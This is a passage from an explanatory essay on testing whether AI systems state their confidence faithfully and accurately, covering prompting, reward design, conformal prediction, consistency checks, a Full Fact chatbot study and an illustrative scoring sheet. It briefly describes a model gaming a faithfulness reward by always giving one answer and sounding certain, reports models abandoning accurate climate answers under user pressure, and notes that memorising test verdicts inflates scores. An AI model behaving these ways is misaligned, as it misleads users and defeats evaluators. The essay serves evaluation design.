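Prompting a model is easier than training it. In *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), one language model writes instructions that tell another to reflect on how sure it is and to work that into its answer. Across 14 models and ten sets of questions, these instructions improved faithfulness by 61% in the best case, and human judges preferred the results in 83% of comparisons. Most of the models were ordinary chat models from 2024 and early 2025. When Gani and colleagues later tested models that reason at length, prompts with the same aim barely changed the scores. Developers probably can't rely on a prompt to make a current reasoning model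 word its doubts well.

Liu's team also report that methods for matching confidence to accuracy can make a model's wording less faithful to its internal confidence. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has high internal confidence, so a method that lowers its stated confidence makes its wording less faithful. But the lower stated confidence better matches the model's accuracy, which matters more to the resident.

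A developer could also include faithfulness directly in a reinforcement learning reward. The danger is that a model can match its stated confidence to its internal confidence by changing either one. If internal confidence is measured by how often repeated answers agree, a model can get the full reward by always giving the same answer and always sounding certain. The developer would want the reward to include accuracy or a Brier penalty as well, which would again require an answer key.

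A different approach is to make the claim vaguer instead of hedging it. "Ammonia from the factory's north pipe killed the fish" can become "a chemical spill killed the fish", and then "something in the water killed the fish". Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding how vague to be. The developer runs the system on questions with known answers and finds the confidence cut-off at which, say, 90% of answers contain nothing false once claims below it are dropped or loosened. The system then applies that cut-off to new answers. The 90% holds only as an average, and only if new questions resemble the old ones. Moon's rescaling fell short because it relied on the same assumption about new questions.

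An explanation can also be too vague to be useful, as "something in the water" is, even though it is almost certainly true. The method works best for explanations when the vaguer claim is still informative, such as "the fish suffocated".

### Testing when nobody knows the answer

Old scientific disputes are one source of answers to test against. A tester could give a system the evidence about light that physicists had in 1822 and check that it grades the wave theory as favoured, not accepted.

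The model's training data includes how the dispute was resolved, and telling the model to ignore everything after 1822 is unlikely to work. The tester could disguise the case by changing the names and replacing light with an invented substance, though a good model may still recognize it. Training a model only on text from before the cut-off would be more reliable but much more expensive.

The test also needs disputes where the leading theory lost, such as those over Darwin's pangenesis and the heart drugs that turned out to increase deaths. If the leading theory won in every case, a system could do well by always favouring it.

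Testing a system on questions that were settled only after its training avoids the problem of hindsight. The tester records the system's grades now, blocks web searches that could reveal the result, and scores the grades when the laboratory report or accident inquiry comes out. This is slow and takes many questions. If a perfectly calibrated system makes 20 claims with 70% confidence, the share that prove true could easily be anywhere from 50% to 90% by chance. With 100 claims, the range narrows to about 61–79%. The test will also contain too many easy cases, because a fish kill with a clear cause may be explained within a week, while one with a murky cause may never be.

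When no future result will settle a question, testers can compare the system's answers with surveys of experts and mark it down for false balance or false consensus. This checks whether the system describes expert opinion correctly. But the experts may be wrong, and a system that has found the survey online will pass without weighing the evidence.

### Checks for consistency

Testers can find some faults without checking a system's ratings against an outside standard. If its separate ratings for the crash, the spill and disease add up to 180%, as in the earlier example, at least one of them is wrong.

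A model's confidence in an answer should also stay the same when only the wording changes. Xia and colleagues tested five ways of measuring confidence on nine models, including GPT-4o, using factual questions in English. They checked whether confidence in an answer stayed the same when they reworded the prompt, whether it was the same for two answers with the same meaning, and whether it differed for answers with different meanings.

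Asking the model for a number was the least consistent method. GPT-4o's stated confidence in one answer, about a children's television series, ranged from 5% to 95% depending on how the request was worded. Some requests asked for a "probability" and others for "certainty", and some used a scale from 0 to 10 or a list of phrases, but none of these differences should affect the model's confidence. If a system's grade for the oxygen crash depends on such details, the resident is seeing a result of how the request happened to be worded.

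Some methods were steady because they gave different answers similar confidence. Asked for the genre of the sitcom *Amen*, a Mistral model stated 85–95% confidence in each of several wrong answers, including drama, rock and reggae. The method with the best Brier score of the five, a small model trained to predict whether an answer was correct, did worse than random numbers at giving different answers different confidence.

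Their simulation helps explain how that can happen. A method that used only the difficulty of each question, and not the answer, had a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Both are good scores, but such a method couldn't help anyone choose between the crash and the spill.

A tester should be careful about what counts as the same question. "Why did the fish die?" and "What killed the fish?" should get the same grade. "Did the factory kill the fish?" is a different question, so a system is right to give it a different answer.

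The grade should not depend on who seems to be asking, either. The tester can ask the question neutrally, then as a resident who blames the factory, then as the manager who blames the weather. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026), a study backed by UNESCO and University College London found that every model it tested gave up accurate answers about the climate after users challenged them. "Eventually" is vague, and a model that gives in at once is much worse than one that holds out through a long argument, so a useful test would record how long each one lasted.

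This kind of test also needs a version in which the asker supplies real evidence, such as the page from the factory's log, because otherwise a system that never changes its answer will get full marks.

An answer that passes all of these checks can still be false. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that systematic errors can escape any method that looks for disagreement between answers.

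### Chatbots that change their answers

In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first results of a test in which its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They marked the answers to 22 questions by hand on whether they were accurate, up to date, consistent, open about sources and uncertainty, and balanced on civic matters. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

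Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main false claims behind the sensitive questions. Many of the recurring faults involved misplaced confidence. Chatbots presented outdated rules as current, and several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had different rules. In a handful of cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

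Twenty-two questions are too few to show how often chatbots change their answers in general. But repeating the questions daily reveals changes that a single round of testing would miss. A tester who asked only on the day the chatbot was right would have marked it correct, even though a user who asked on the day it was wrong would have had no warning.

A system is right to change its answer when there is new evidence. In an earlier trial, Full Fact found 39 major errors in five months, including cases where chatbots declared an AI-generated picture of a damaged aircraft window to be real. Some of them rightly corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles. The chatbots' mistake was to sound confident on the first day, when nobody had checked the picture and they could say at most "it may be real, but I can't confirm it".

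A tester needs to save the sources the chatbot found each day to tell the two kinds of change apart. The system is unstable if its grade changes between Sunday and Monday when the sources are the same. It also fails if a new laboratory report has appeared and the grade does not change.

### A scoring sheet for the three grades

The tests so far mostly use probabilities, but the resident reads a sentence. A scoring sheet for the grades therefore has to start from what readers take that sentence to mean.

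First, a panel of specialists grades each explanation as plausible, favoured or accepted, using the tests described earlier and only the evidence available to the system. Ordinary readers then see the system's answer, without the panel's verdict, and choose which of the three grades it conveys. The answer loses no points if the two grades match, 1 point if they are one grade apart, and 4 if they are two apart. The penalty is the square of the distance between the grades, as in the Brier score. Overstatements and understatements of the same size lose the same number of points, so that a system can't avoid penalties by hedging everything.

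Here is a made-up tally of 100 answers:

| Panel's grade | Readers took it as plausible | As favoured | As accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 24 | 12 | 4 | 40 |
| Favoured | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Accepted | 1 | 4 | 15 | 20 |

The system conveyed the right grade in 64 answers, sounded too sure in 25 and not sure enough in 11. It was one grade off in 31 answers and two grades off in 5, so it lost 31 + 20 = 51 points.

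For comparison, a system that said "probably" about everything would lose 60 points, because it would be one grade off for all 40 plausible explanations and all 20 accepted ones. By this measure, weighing the evidence has made the tested system only 15% better than a fixed phrase. Most of its remaining loss comes from sounding too sure, so the developer can start by correcting that.

The panel could be wrong, so the sheet should also record what happened to any explanation that later evidence settled. In practice that would be a minority. If it were all 100, the results might look like this:

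| Grade conveyed | Answers | Proved true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 31 | 8 | 26% |
| Favoured | 41 | 28 | 68% |
| Accepted | 28 | 24 | 86% |

The grades are in the right order, and "favoured" is about where it should be. "Accepted" is less reliable than it should be, since four of the 28 explanations that the system presented as settled were false. That could be bad luck, but if such claims were really 95% reliable, four or more of the 28 would be false only about one time in 20. If readers take the three wordings to mean 25%, 70% and 97%, the Brier score is 0.186, and those four answers account for a fifth of it.

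The consistency checks belong on the sheet as separate lines. The second column shows what the fixed "probably" would score.

| Check, out of 100 answers | Example system | Always "probably" |
|---|---|---|
| Conveys the panel's grade | 64 | 40 |
| Keeps the grade when the tester rewords the question | 81 | 100 |
| Keeps the grade when the asker takes a side | 72 | 100 |
| Changes the grade when the tester adds a decisive fact | 77 | 0 |

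Averaging the four lines would give the example system 73.5 and the fixed phrase 60, which would make a system that ignores all evidence look respectable. Testers should therefore publish the lines separately. Developers should keep the questions out of training, because a model that had memorized the panel's 100 verdicts would score perfectly but still couldn't give the resident a sound answer about the lake.
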